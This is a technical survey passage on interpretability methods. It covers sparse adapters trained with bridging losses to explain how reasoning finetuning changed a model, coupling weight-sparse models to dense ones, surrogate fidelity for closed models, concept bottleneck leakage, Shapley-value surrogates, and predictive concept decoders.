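$$\mathcal{L} = KL(y, \hat y) + \sum_{\ell} \frac{\|\hat h_\ell - h_\ell\|^2}{\|h_\ell\|^2} + \mathcal{L}_{r \to t} + \mathcal{L}_{t \to r} + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \|d^{\ell}_i\|\, a^{\ell}_i$$

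Here $y$ and $\hat y$ are the next-token probabilities of the target and the replacement model, and $h_\ell$ is the target's residual stream. The first term is the loss from end-to-end SAE training. The second is the squared error at every layer, scaled by the size of the true activations. In the sparsity term, $a^\ell_i$ is a feature's activity and $d^\ell_i$ is the direction it writes. Multiplying the activity by the direction's length prevents the adapter from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activity and lengthening the direction to compensate.

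The two remaining terms are the bridging losses, which run one model's activations through the other model's remaining layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{r \to t} = \sum_{\ell} KL\big(y,\ M_{>\ell}(\hat h_\ell)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{t \to r} = \sum_{\ell} KL\big(y,\ \hat M_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\big)$$

$M_{>\ell}$ stands for the target's layers after $\ell$, and $\hat M_{>\ell}$ for the replacement model's. In the first loss, the replacement model runs up to layer $\ell$ and the target finishes the computation. In the second, the target runs up to layer $\ell$ and the replacement model finishes.

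Suppose the adapter in layer 5 wrongly adds 2 to some coordinate and the adapter in layer 6 subtracts it. The final prediction is correct, so the output KL is zero. But if the target runs the layers after layer 5, nothing removes the extra 2. If the target runs the first five layers and the replacement model runs the rest, the coordinate ends up 2 too low. The bridging losses penalise both errors according to their effect on the prediction, whereas the squared-error term depends only on their numerical size.

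Choosing each layer of a 28-layer model from one of two models gives about 268 million possible mixtures. The bridging losses cover only the 54 that switch models exactly once. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) proposed training on these as a first-order approximation to training on every mixture. Hu and colleagues reduce the compute further by choosing one switching layer at random at each training step. Even so, they estimate that the output and bridging losses together roughly triple the training compute.

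### How closely the copy matches

Hu and colleagues trained adapters for two pairs of models. The smaller pair has Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the target, with 28 layers and 8,192 adapter features per layer. The larger pair has Qwen2.5-32B as the base and QwQ-32B as the target, with 64 layers and 16,384 features per layer. They trained the adapters on 50,000 reasoning transcripts, about 380 million tokens.

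The researchers used two reference models for the 7B pair. One, the hybrid, is the replacement model without adapters, so it shows how much the target's attention and embeddings achieve alone. The other is the hybrid with all its MLP weights finetuned to match the target's output probabilities, with no sparsity limit. The table gives each model's top-1 error, the share of tokens for which its most likely next token differs from the target's. It also shows how often the model's answers to benchmark questions degenerated into repetition, at which point the researchers cut them off.

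| Model | Top-1 error | Answers cut off for repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% | not reported |
| Hybrid | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Adapters, 0.1 active features | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Adapters, 10 active features | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Fully finetuned MLPs | 8.5% | 1.2% |

The adapters are very sparse compared with ordinary transcoders and SAEs, which typically need 20 to 200 active features per token. They can be this sparse because they only have to reproduce the difference between two MLPs. An L0 of 1 for an adapter means that this difference is simple, at least on this text. It doesn't measure how complicated the MLPs themselves are.

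To test whether the adapters match the target layer by layer, the researchers put them into only the first few layers, the last few, or a single one, and left the rest of the target unchanged. The KL divergence fell steadily as they replaced fewer layers, so later adapters don't seem to depend on correcting the mistakes of earlier ones. The single-layer test is harder because replacing a middle layer means switching from the target to an adapter and back, and the bridging losses never cover two switches.

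Adapters trained without the bridging losses still had a very low squared error at every layer, but their KL divergence was higher in these partial replacements, especially when they replaced only the last layers. Squared error alone would not have revealed this problem. When only the last layers are replaced, the adapters receive the target's exact activations instead of the slightly wrong ones they saw during training. Without bridging, the later adapters may have become tuned to the earlier ones' errors.

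The adapter features are about as easy to describe as neurons. On their strongest examples, they scored 0.82–0.84 in a detection test, compared with 0.80 for MLP neurons. On examples from the whole range of activity, the features scored 0.69–0.73. Hu and colleagues didn't run this harder test on neurons, so it is unclear which would do better. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, neurons' scores fell further than transcoder features' when the examples included weak activations.

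### Most of the difference is not about reasoning

Each adapter feature helps explain the effect of finetuning, so the features are a rough list of what finetuning changed in the MLPs. Crosscoders, an older tool for comparing models, learn one dictionary that reconstructs both models' activations. Researchers then have to guess which features belong to only one model, usually by comparing the lengths of each feature's output directions for the two models, and many of these guesses are wrong.

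Hu and colleagues used a language model to sort the features of one 7B adapter, which had 1.4 active features per token. It classed about 48% as general language features, such as those for punctuation, and 37% as technical features for mathematics, science or code. Only about 9% concerned distinctive behaviours of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or checking a result. Hu and colleagues reported about 8% in the first version of the paper, from February 2026. They also sorted the MLP neurons of the base model and the target the same way, and about 3% in each concerned reasoning.

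Reasoning training can lead an adapter to learn a feature for something as ordinary as punctuation by changing the strength of a computation the model already had. For example, if finetuning makes an MLP write its "a surname comes next" direction 10% more strongly after "Dr", the adapter needs a feature that responds to "Dr", even though the model has learned nothing new about surnames. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish new computation from an old computation whose output has been slightly rescaled or rotated. The training text also affects which features the adapters learn. It was 71% mathematics, 21% code and 8% science, so the adapters could often reduce their loss with technical features.

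The researchers then removed each group of features. The table shows the resulting KL divergence on a fixed set of transcripts, and the average change in accuracy and response length on four mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Group removed | Features | KL divergence | Accuracy (points) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 16,200 | 0.053 | −2.9 | −4,422 |
| Technical | 64,500 | 0.025 | −1.7 | −1,186 |
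| General language | 84,700 | 0.054 | −2.7 | −2,240 |

The reasoning features had about as much effect on predictions as the language features, although there were only a fifth as many. Removing the reasoning features reduced accuracy the most, though the differences are small and two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions. According to the paper's abstract, features unrelated to reasoning "disproportionately affect benchmark performance rather than response length", but this is true only of the ratio between their effects on performance and length.

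A very small group of 811 "template" features, which are active at fixed positions in the formatting around the user's question, accounts for about two-thirds of the full adapter's accuracy gain over the hybrid, with little increase in response length. With only these adapter features, the replacement model averaged 46.5% accuracy and 1,504 tokens per response, compared with 29.4% and 1,237 tokens for the hybrid, which has no adapter features, and 55.2% and 7,216 tokens for the full adapter. The template features may help by stopping the hybrid from falling into repetition, in which case much of the gain has little to do with longer reasoning.

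### Where "Wait" comes from

Reasoning models often interrupt their reasoning with words such as "Wait" or "Hmm". Hu and colleagues traced one example with an attribution graph whose connections run through the base model's weights. After about 1,100 tokens of work on a competition problem, the target model had reached the correct answer, 70, but its most likely next token was "Wait".

The largest contributions came from features that directly promote hesitation words. These features depended mostly on signals that passed from the token embeddings through the base model, and partly on the template features. The graph showed no meaningful contribution from the token "70", and no adapter features for checking the answer or expressing doubt. Hu and colleagues conclude that finetuning's changes trigger hesitation reflexively, using representations already in the base model. The base MLPs could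 still carry out some check, and finetuning could also have added one to the attention layers, whose changes the adapters don't break down into features.

The researchers next searched the whole adapter for features of these two kinds. They found 4,812 that strongly promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively". Together with the 811 template features, these make up about 2.5% of the dictionary. Removing all of them reduced the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved response length. Accuracy did not change on three benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of 30 competition problems.

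Removing features chosen for promoting "wait" should make the word rarer, so part of this result is expected. Adding features to the hybrid was more informative. Template features alone brought the rate of "wait" to 0.2 per 1,000 tokens, and hesitation features alone brought it to 1.5. Adding both restored the full rate of 5.5 and about three-quarters of the response length, so the two groups interact.

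A final experiment tested the target model, which contains no adapter. The researchers added a copy of the selected features with their effect reversed. They halved the effect because full strength made the output incoherent. Responses became shorter, and accuracy fell somewhat more than in the replacement model. This is some of the best evidence that the features describe the target, because the researchers intervened in the target directly.

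### Training text from another model

The 7B target learned to reason from 800,000 samples written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The adapters trained on transcripts from a different model, QwQ-32B, but they still had to match the 7B target's activations and probabilities on those transcripts. A change that matters mainly for text in DeepSeek-R1's style would add little to the loss on QwQ's transcripts, so the adapters could miss it.

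The fully finetuned MLPs could in principle reach zero error, since the target's own MLP weights would be a perfect solution. Their remaining 8.5% error must therefore come from the training data and the optimisation, not from a limit on what the MLPs can represent. Adapters with ten active features came within 0.7 percentage points of this figure, so the sparse form seems to add little error.

For the 32B pair, QwQ-32B was the target and also generated the training text, and the adapters nearly matched its benchmark accuracy. This fits the view that the remaining accuracy gap in the 7B pair comes from the mismatch between the target and the model that generated the text. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the 32B models are larger and their adapters have more features. Training two sets of adapters for the 7B pair, one on the target's own transcripts and one on QwQ's, would isolate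 the effect of the mismatch.

### Coupling a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues developed the bridging loss to explain an ordinary model through a separate model built to be interpretable. In their weight-sparse Transformers, training sets most weights to zero, so each neuron is connected to only a few others. In the sparsest versions, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

They trained these models on Python code and looked for the smallest set of connections that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar training loss. One circuit, which decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The replication *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* found faults in the method for extracting such circuits, though not in weight-sparse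 training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret many of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in dense models.

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so they are unlikely to replace them. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to couple a sparse model to an existing dense one. Unlike a base model and its finetuned version, these two have unrelated internal coordinates, so each needs a translation of the other's activations. Before every attention and MLP part, an encoder $f_i$ translates dense activations $h^d_i$ into sparse ones $h^s_i$, and a decoder $g_i$ translates them back. One loss term trains the translations:

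$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{translate}} = \sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h^d_i),\, h^s_i\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h^s_i),\, h^d_i\big)$$

where NMSE is normalised squared error. The bridging losses then run translated activations from one model through the rest of the other and compare the result with the dense model's predictions. The sparse model also trains on ordinary text prediction, so its target is partly the dense model and partly the text itself.

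Each encoder and decoder pair works like an SAE whose code is the sparse model's residual stream. Unlike an ordinary SAE, the sparse model also specifies how the features at one layer produce those at the next, in weights that a person can follow.

To see whether the coupling reveals anything about the dense model, the researchers made a change in the sparse model and translated it. They chose one channel $j$ by hand and compared its activity on two prompts that differ in one respect. They then added this vector to the dense model's activations:

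$$\Delta h^d = s\,\big(c_j^{\text{other}} - c_j^{\text{actual}}\big)\, g_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the channel's activity, $g_j$ is the dense direction that the decoder assigns to it, and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. In the first test, the prompt contained a string that began with a double quotation mark, and the change made the channel's activity resemble its activity for a single quotation mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second test, a similar change after "return True" made the dense model more likely to write a colon, as it would after "while True", but the effect was weaker.

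These results show that the coupling can find directions that influence the dense model in the expected way. The dense model may still use a different circuit, because a direction can carry the right information even if the layers before and after it work differently. The evidence also comes from only two hand-picked channels in one four-layer dense model, and the researchers call it preliminary. For larger models, they suggest coupling a sparse model only on a narrow range of text that matters for safety, such as text about deception or refusals.

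### When one model stands in for another

All this training requires access to the target's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. They can instead study an open model and hope that the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) measures how well they do by comparing 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, none of them trained to imitate another for the study.

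Their main test used 3,270 examples from BoolQ, a collection of passages that each come with a true-or-false question. Some commercial services report the log-probabilities of a few likely next tokens. The difference between two of these is the log-odds of the answer:

$$\ell(x) = \ln P(\text{true} \mid x) - \ln P(\text{false} \mid x) = z \cdot v$$

Here $z$ is the model's final internal vector after normalisation, and $v$ is the difference between the unembedding vectors for "true" and "false". The softmax denominator cancels, so an outsider can measure the position of a closed model's final vector along $v$ without seeing the vector.

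Deleting a sentence from the prompt and measuring the change in log-odds shows how much the answer depends on that sentence. If the probabilities of "true" and "false" go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.41, and the sentence's attribution is 1.79. In terms of the final vector, the attribution is

$$\Delta \ell = \|\Delta z\|\,\|v\| \cos(\Delta z, v)$$

It is large only if the deletion changes the vector a lot and in a direction that matters for the answer.

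Chlenski and colleagues define four levels of agreement. Prediction fidelity compares the log-odds, and attribution fidelity compares the effects of deletions. Mechanistic fidelity compares internal signals, so it requires two open models. Cross-level fidelity tests whether an open model's internal signals predict the other model's attributions. They measured each level on BoolQ as $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values that a linear function of the other's explains.

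| Level | Quantity compared | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds of the answer | 0.718 |
| Attribution | Effect of deleting each sentence | 0.451 |
| Mechanistic | Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
| Mechanistic | Size of the change in the final vector | 0.843 |
| Mechanistic | Alignment of that change with $v$ | 0.201 |
| Cross-level | One model's attention, another's attributions | 0.002 |

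The first two rows cover all 55 pairs of models, and the mechanistic rows cover the ten pairs of open models with accessible internals. For those ten pairs, the median was 0.650 for prediction and 0.399 for attribution. $r^2$ is a lenient measure of agreement, because it equals 1 even when one model's log-odds are always three times as large as the other's, which KL divergence would count as a disagreement.

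Models that give similar answers thus often rely on different parts of the text. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the gap between prediction fidelity (0.719) and attribution fidelity (0.168) was wider. Random variation explains little of this gap, because repeated runs of the same models were consistent enough to allow an attribution fidelity of at least 0.913 for every pair.

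Part of the gap arises because prediction fidelity pools questions whose answer is "true" with those whose answer is "false". Most of the models give high log-odds when the correct answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false", so two accurate models will correlate even if their confidence varies for unrelated reasons. Median prediction fidelity was 0.498 on "true" questions and 0.407 on "false" ones, while median attribution fidelity was 0.428 and 0.429. On questions that both models answered correctly, attribution fidelity was higher than prediction fidelity, although selecting these questions narrows the range of log-odds and so tends to lower their correlation.

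### Similar attention, different reasons

The paper calls its other main finding an "access–validity inversion". Attention patterns, which require access to a model's internals, are very similar across models but give almost no information about which sentences affect the answer. Deleting sentences, which requires only log-probabilities, measures those effects directly. A researcher who saw two models attend to the same sentences could easily and wrongly conclude that they answer for the same reasons.

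The figure of 0.002 understates how well attention tracks the effect of deleting a sentence, because attention weights can't be negative but a deletion can shift an answer either way. When the researchers compared attention with only the size of the effect, the median rose to 0.199. Some of the agreement between internal signals reflects a segment's role and position rather than its content. The size of the change in the final vector still had an $r^2$ of 0.681 when they shuffled its values among segments with the same position and the same role, such as instructions or question. For sentences in the passage, shuffling lowered the $r^2$ from 0.599 to 0.046, so there the signal does depend on content. For these sentences, it also explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, compared with 10.8% across all segments.

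A second kind of intervention gave a similar result. On a test of logical inference, replacing the standard instructions with optimised ones raised the models' average agreement in log-odds from 0.385 to 0.480. But the shifts that the new instructions caused in the models' answers were only weakly correlated, with an average $r^2$ of 0.092.

Some open models are useful stand-ins for closed models on particular questions. Chlenski and colleagues measured how often Qwen 2.5-14B identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer. In the third of prompts where a single segment supported the answer most strongly, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. In the other prompts, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its own answer did not help identify the prompts where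 it would be right about GPT-4o.

The study uses only tasks with a few fixed answers, and it does not test whether SAE features or circuits found in one model exist in another. Deletion shows which text matters to a model but not how the model uses it. The method also loses data when a closed model is very confident, because the unlikely answer drops off the list of reported tokens. For pairs that include GPT-4.1, only about 75% of the deletions were usable. The GPT-5 and Claude families don't report log-probabilities, so outsiders can't use this method to check a stand-in for them.

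## Learning from true labels or from a teacher's predictions

Some components learn to predict a label for each input, such as the species of bird in a photograph. Researchers can train them on the true labels or on another model's predictions. The readable part of these components is usually a list of named concepts.

### Predicting concepts first

A concept bottleneck model predicts which concepts are present in an input and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. In an example from MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, a model detects "yellow legs" and "blue wings" before it identifies a barn swallow. A simple layer of weights usually makes the second prediction, though a language model can also make it from the list of concepts.

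Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes the general form. A concept encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into concept scores, and a label predictor $f$ turns the scores into an answer. Joint training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}\big(g(x),\, c\big)$$

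$y$ is the answer and $c$ is a list of yes-or-no concept annotations. In sequential training, $g$ first learns to predict the annotations, and $f$ then learns to predict $y$ from the trained $g$'s scores. In independent training, $f$ learns to predict $y$ from the annotations instead.

People fix the meaning of a named concept in advance, so its score can be right or wrong, unlike the activation of an SAE feature. Users can also correct the score. For example, a radiologist who sees bone spurs on an X-ray can set that concept's score to 1 and check how the model's answer changes.

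### Two targets and two questions

The annotations supervise only the middle of the model. For the final answer, researchers can train the component to do the task by using cross-entropy to the true label, or to do it the way the teacher model does by using KL divergence from the teacher's predictions.

Suppose the truth is A, and the original model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.7.

| Component | Probability of A | Cross-entropy to the true label | KL from the original model |
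|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Second component | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.03 |

The second component is a more accurate classifier, but it explains the original model less well because it predicts A and so cannot show why the original model predicts B.

Training on the label would make even a perfect copy of the teacher less faithful. If the component gives A a probability $q_A$ and the teacher gives it $p_A$, the slope of the loss with respect to A's logit is $q_A - 1$ for the label and $q_A - p_A$ for the teacher. For the exact copy, these are −0.7 and 0, so only training on the label changes A's logit, by raising it. If the two losses are added with equal weight, as is common in distillation, the total is lowest when $q_A$ is 0.65. This is halfway between the teacher's 0.3 and the label's 1, and it reverses the teacher's choice.

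Over a whole data set, training on labels moves a component's predictions towards the true frequency of each answer for each kind of input. If the original model's probabilities match those frequencies, training on labels and training on the model's predictions favour the same component. The two targets differ where the original model is wrong or is over- or underconfident, and those are often the cases that most need explaining.

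### Early copies of a teacher

*ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) explained fraud detectors with a component trained on both concept labels and the scores of the detector, which served as the teacher. One part of the component predicted concepts that fraud analysts use, and the other weighted these predictions to reproduce the detector's score. When both parts were trained together, their score differed from that of a tree-based detector by 8.6 percentage points on average. When the concept part was trained first and then kept fixed, the difference rose to 11.9 points, but the concept predictions were more accurate. Their average AUC, the chance that a transaction with a concept scores higher than one without it, was 78.1%, compared with 76.4% under joint training. Bento and colleagues use the term "task contamination" to describe how training to match the detector degrades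 concepts that the component had already learned.

*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses no concept labels. Its component finds its own concepts and must use them both to rebuild the input and to predict the original model's output, the latter through small decision trees. It can also generate new inputs for the original model to label, as TREPAN did. People have to work out what each concept means by changing its value and looking at the generated input.

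### Selecting concepts with a teacher

An SAE has thousands of candidate concepts, far more than most tasks need. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao et al., 2026) uses a teacher to choose a short list. For images, the teacher is a small network that classifies the output of a frozen vision model. An SAE trained on the same vision model provides 8,192 features. Each feature's value for an image is its highest activation on any patch.

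AnyBottle adds one concept at a time. Let $Y_T$ be the teacher's outputs on all the training images, and $C_S$ the values of the concepts selected so far, plus a constant. Each round fits $Y_T$ as a linear function of $C_S$ and keeps the residual:

$$R = Y_T - C_S \hat W$$

The method takes the 200 images with the largest residuals and finds patches that matter to the teacher but not to the current bottleneck. Features that are active on these patches go on a shortlist of up to 30. The next concept is the one with the highest score

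$$s_j = \frac{\|c_j^{\top} R\|}{\|c_j\|}$$

where $c_j$ holds feature $j$'s values on all the images. The score is high when the feature's activity lines up with what the current concepts fail to explain. On a set of ten everyday object classes, for example, the eleventh round added a concept for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws.

Before selection, Stammer and colleagues finetune the SAE end to end on the task. For images, they use KL divergence from the teacher's predictions plus a small squared-error term. For text, they use KL alone, which did best on validation data. The table compares finetuned SAEs with the same SAE before finetuning and gives accuracy gaps in percentage points relative to the teacher.

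| Data set | Concepts, before | Concepts, finetuned | Accuracy gap, before | Accuracy gap, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (10 classes) | 81 | 34 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Dog breeds (10) | 36 | 37 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| Machines (15) | 182 | 110 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Animals and machines (20) | 58 | 76 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Flowers (102) | 404 | 166 | −1.9 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions (7) | 358 | 447 | −12.4 | −2.2 |

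Finetuning helped most on flowers and skin lesions, where the general-purpose SAE was a poor fit. It also made the image regions that activate each concept more alike on four of the six data sets, but less alike on dog breeds and on the mixed set. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of KL, because the finetuned SAEs were also trained on the task's own images. Training with squared error on those images might have produced some of the same gains.

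The selection procedure also matters. Averaged over the six data sets, it chose 145 concepts and came within 0.4 points of the teacher's accuracy, while random selection used 231 concepts and fell 2.1 points short. A linear classifier on the whole SAE used 16 to 60 times as many concepts on five of the data sets.

### What the teacher determines

AnyBottle takes its concepts from the teacher, and its final layer learns how to combine them from the true labels. Stammer and colleagues warn that if a teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it. This is true of the choice of concepts, but training on labels can move the final predictions away from the teacher's mistakes.

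The accuracy gap, the main metric, doesn't measure how often the bottleneck and the teacher agree. Two classifiers that are both right 90% of the time may disagree on 20% of inputs. On flowers, the bottleneck was more accurate than the teacher, so it can't have copied every prediction.

A test with a weak teacher shows the difference between the two questions more clearly. The task was to identify a sentence's role in a medical abstract, such as background or methods, from five options. The teacher, the small language model Gemma 3 1B, answered from a prompt and was right about 28% of the time. The bottleneck, using 23 concepts selected to match this teacher, was right 44% of the time. A linear classifier trained on labels, with access to the whole SAE, reached 71%. The SAE's features therefore contained much more information about the task than this teacher's predictions did. The bottleneck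 also doesn't fully reproduce the teacher's predictions, since the two must disagree on at least 16% of cases when each class is weighted equally.

### Concepts at several layers

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) attaches a small concept readout to each of several Transformer layers. Each readout turns a token's activations into a vector of concept values, multiplies each value by a learned gate between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average over the tokens. The final classifier receives only these averages and learns how much weight to give each layer for each label. The readouts leave the residual stream unchanged, so the bottleneck limits what information reaches the classifier but not what passes between the Transformer's layers.

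Training uses the true labels as targets, with added penalties that favour sparse concepts with little overlap. It uses no teacher or concept annotations. Language models then propose a name for each concept from text that activates it.

How much accuracy the concept model loses depends on the task. On comments with 28 emotion labels, it had an average F1 score of 0.459 across the labels, compared with 0.523 for an ordinary finetuned RoBERTa. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels found. Freezing an already finetuned RoBERTa and training only the concept readouts and the final classifier raised the score to 0.509. On toxic comments, the concept model scored 0.708 and the ordinary model 0.716. When the task was to fill in a missing verb from the whole vocabulary of a Qwen model, the right word was among the top ten guesses 80.9% of the time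 with concepts and 86.8% without.

Removing the ten concepts that most supported an emotion label reduced the label's probability by 0.28 on average, while removing random concepts had almost no effect. The predictions therefore depend on the concepts, but Ranjbar and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the concepts readable. The reduction was larger, 0.37, in a version trained without the penalties, even though its concepts overlapped more.

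These models show how a classifier can recognise emotions through a limited set of concepts, but not how the ordinary RoBERTa classifier does it. The frozen version comes closest because it takes that classifier's activations as input, but it learns a new way to turn them into predictions. Training it on the classifier's probabilities instead of the true labels would be a small change, and would make it an attempt to explain that classifier.

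### When scores carry more than their names

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information that isn't part of the named concept. For example, crows and ravens both have black wings, so knowing that a bird has black wings doesn't help to tell them apart. But if a concept bottleneck model gives "black wings" a score of 0.90 for every crow and 0.95 for every raven, the next layer can use the difference to identify the species, even though both scores are correct when rounded to yes or no.

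Espinosa Zarlenga defines two kinds using mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ the model's representation of it and $Y$ the answer, task leakage occurs when

$$I(\hat C_i;\, Y) > I(C_i;\, Y)$$

In the other kind, the representation reveals more about a different concept than the true value would.

Joint training encourages leakage because the answer loss also changes the concept encoder. Concept annotations discourage leakage only weakly, because small differences between correct scores have little effect on the concept loss. For example, with equal numbers of crows and ravens, lowering the crows' score from 0.95 to 0.90 raises the average concept loss by only 0.027, but can let the answer loss fall from 0.69, the value for a guess between the two species, to almost zero. True labels encourage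 leakage whenever the concepts alone don't determine the answer. A teacher's predictions can also encourage leakage of any information the teacher uses, including the causes of its mistakes.

Training the encoder first and then freezing it prevents label training from adding extra information to the concept scores, but the label predictor can still use differences that happen to be in them. This leakage can be severe. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, cite an earlier finding that concept models can be about as accurate when random words replace their concepts.

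One remedy is to round the scores to yes or no, as in the "hard" bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. This would remove the signal in the crow example, but it usually makes the list of concepts longer. With yes-or-no values, AnyBottle selected 90 concepts instead of 34 on everyday objects and 335 instead of 166 on flowers, with similar accuracy.

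De Santis and colleagues instead allow only five concepts per prediction, according to MIT News, so the model can't combine weak signals from hundreds of scores. They start with SAE features from an ordinary image classifier, and a language model names the features and labels about 1,000 images for each. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and the final layer learns from the true classes. Much as in AnyBottle, the original classifier supplies the concepts but not the final training target. Their model was more accurate than earlier concept bottlenecks under the same kind of limit, but less accurate than the original classifier.

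Other methods add a loss term to reduce leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises an estimate of leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises the total information that concepts carry about the input, and reports less leakage and higher accuracy on three image benchmarks.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) detects leakage by comparing how well simple classifiers predict the answer from the model's concept scores and from the true concepts, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests models with shuffled concepts. A model that relies on its concepts' meanings should do no better than chance on this test. The paper finds strong leakage in an earlier design whose final layer reads continuous scores. However, a model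 can also have a low leakage score because it bypasses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design had almost no leakage because it predicted the answer directly from the image.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model with no concept for scales can't reliably recognise reptiles unless that information gets through some other way. The proposed safeguard is to train the model to answer well when a user sets every concept to its true value, so that corrections still work. This defence is reasonable for a model meant to do a task, but in a component meant to explain another model, leaked information is a part of the explanation that nobody can read. An explicit error term, like the error nodes in attribution graphs, would at least show how much is missing.

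### Predicting from part of the input

A teacher's predictions can also be the target for a component that sees less of the input than the teacher does. Such components help to compute Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the parts of an input. If $v(s)$ is the prediction when only the parts in set $s$ are visible, the Shapley value of part $i$ out of $d$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{s\,\not\ni\, i} \binom{d-1}{|s|}^{-1} \big( v(s \cup \{i\}) - v(s) \big)$$

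Suppose an image has two patches, and a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 with both hidden, 0.8 with only the first visible, 0.6 with only the second, and 0.9 with both. Revealing the first patch adds 0.3 whether or not the second is visible, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The second patch's value is 0.1 for the same reason. The two values sum to 0.4, the full rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

The difficulty is that an ordinary classifier has rarely seen images with patches missing. Its predictions on them may reflect the unfamiliar masking and not just the loss of content. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) presents AutoGnothi, which trains a surrogate $g$ to reproduce the original model's prediction on the full input from a masked version $x_s$:

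$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,s}\Big[ KL\big(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_s)\big) \Big]$$

The best possible surrogate returns the original model's average prediction over all full inputs that share the visible part. A second component then learns to output the Shapley values directly, using the surrogate's predictions as $v(s)$.

In AutoGnothi, both components are narrow side branches that read the activations of the frozen original model, so its predictions don't change. For a standard image Transformer, the surrogate was about as accurate on masked images as the full copy finetuned by an earlier method, but had 2.2 million trainable parameters instead of 85.8 million. Producing a prediction and an explanation together took 53 milliseconds instead of 95. Training one shared network to both predict and explain lowered the classifier's accuracy by 4 percentage points and made it unclear whether the explanations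 still applied to the original model.

The surrogate can give credit to parts of the input that the original model doesn't use. If a classifier uses only dogs' heads, the surrogate can still infer from a visible body that the hidden part probably contains a dog's head, so the body receives credit for the prediction. AutoGnothi's explanations did slightly better than the earlier method's on tests that reveal or remove the most important patches first, but a surrogate also made the predictions in those tests, so the results don't directly show how the original model responds.

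On restaurant and business reviews, the surrogate was 92.8% accurate on masked text, while the original classifier was 90.1% accurate on full text. If both figures cover the same reviews, the two models disagree on at least 2.7% of them. As with AnyBottle, the surrogate's higher accuracy is a sign that it copies the original imperfectly.

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) explains models that classify graphs, which are networks of connected nodes. Its surrogate instead learns from the original model's outputs on a sample of masked inputs. The surrogate's mathematical form lets its Shapley values be calculated exactly, and its approximation error limits how far they can be from the original model's. This ties the explanation more closely to the original model's behaviour, but also to any odd reactions the model has to inputs with missing parts.

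## Bottlenecks that explain in words

An SAE or transcoder outputs a list of numbers, and someone must then work out what each number means. Two recent designs produce sentences instead. In a predictive concept decoder (PCD), a language model answers questions about another model, using only a short list of concepts found in that model's activations. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model writes a few short paragraphs about an activation, and a second rebuilds the activation from the text. PCDs learn from predictions and NLAs from reconstruction, and either target can reward text that is uninformative about the model or false.

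### Answering questions from a list of concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built a PCD for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they call the subject model. An encoder takes the activation $a$ at each token in layer 15, keeps the $k = 16$ most active of 32,768 concepts, and turns them back into a vector:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

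This has the same form as a TopK SAE, but the loss does not compare $a'$ with $a$. The decoder is a copy of the subject model with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives the vectors $a'$ in place of word embeddings, followed by a question in ordinary text, and must answer it.

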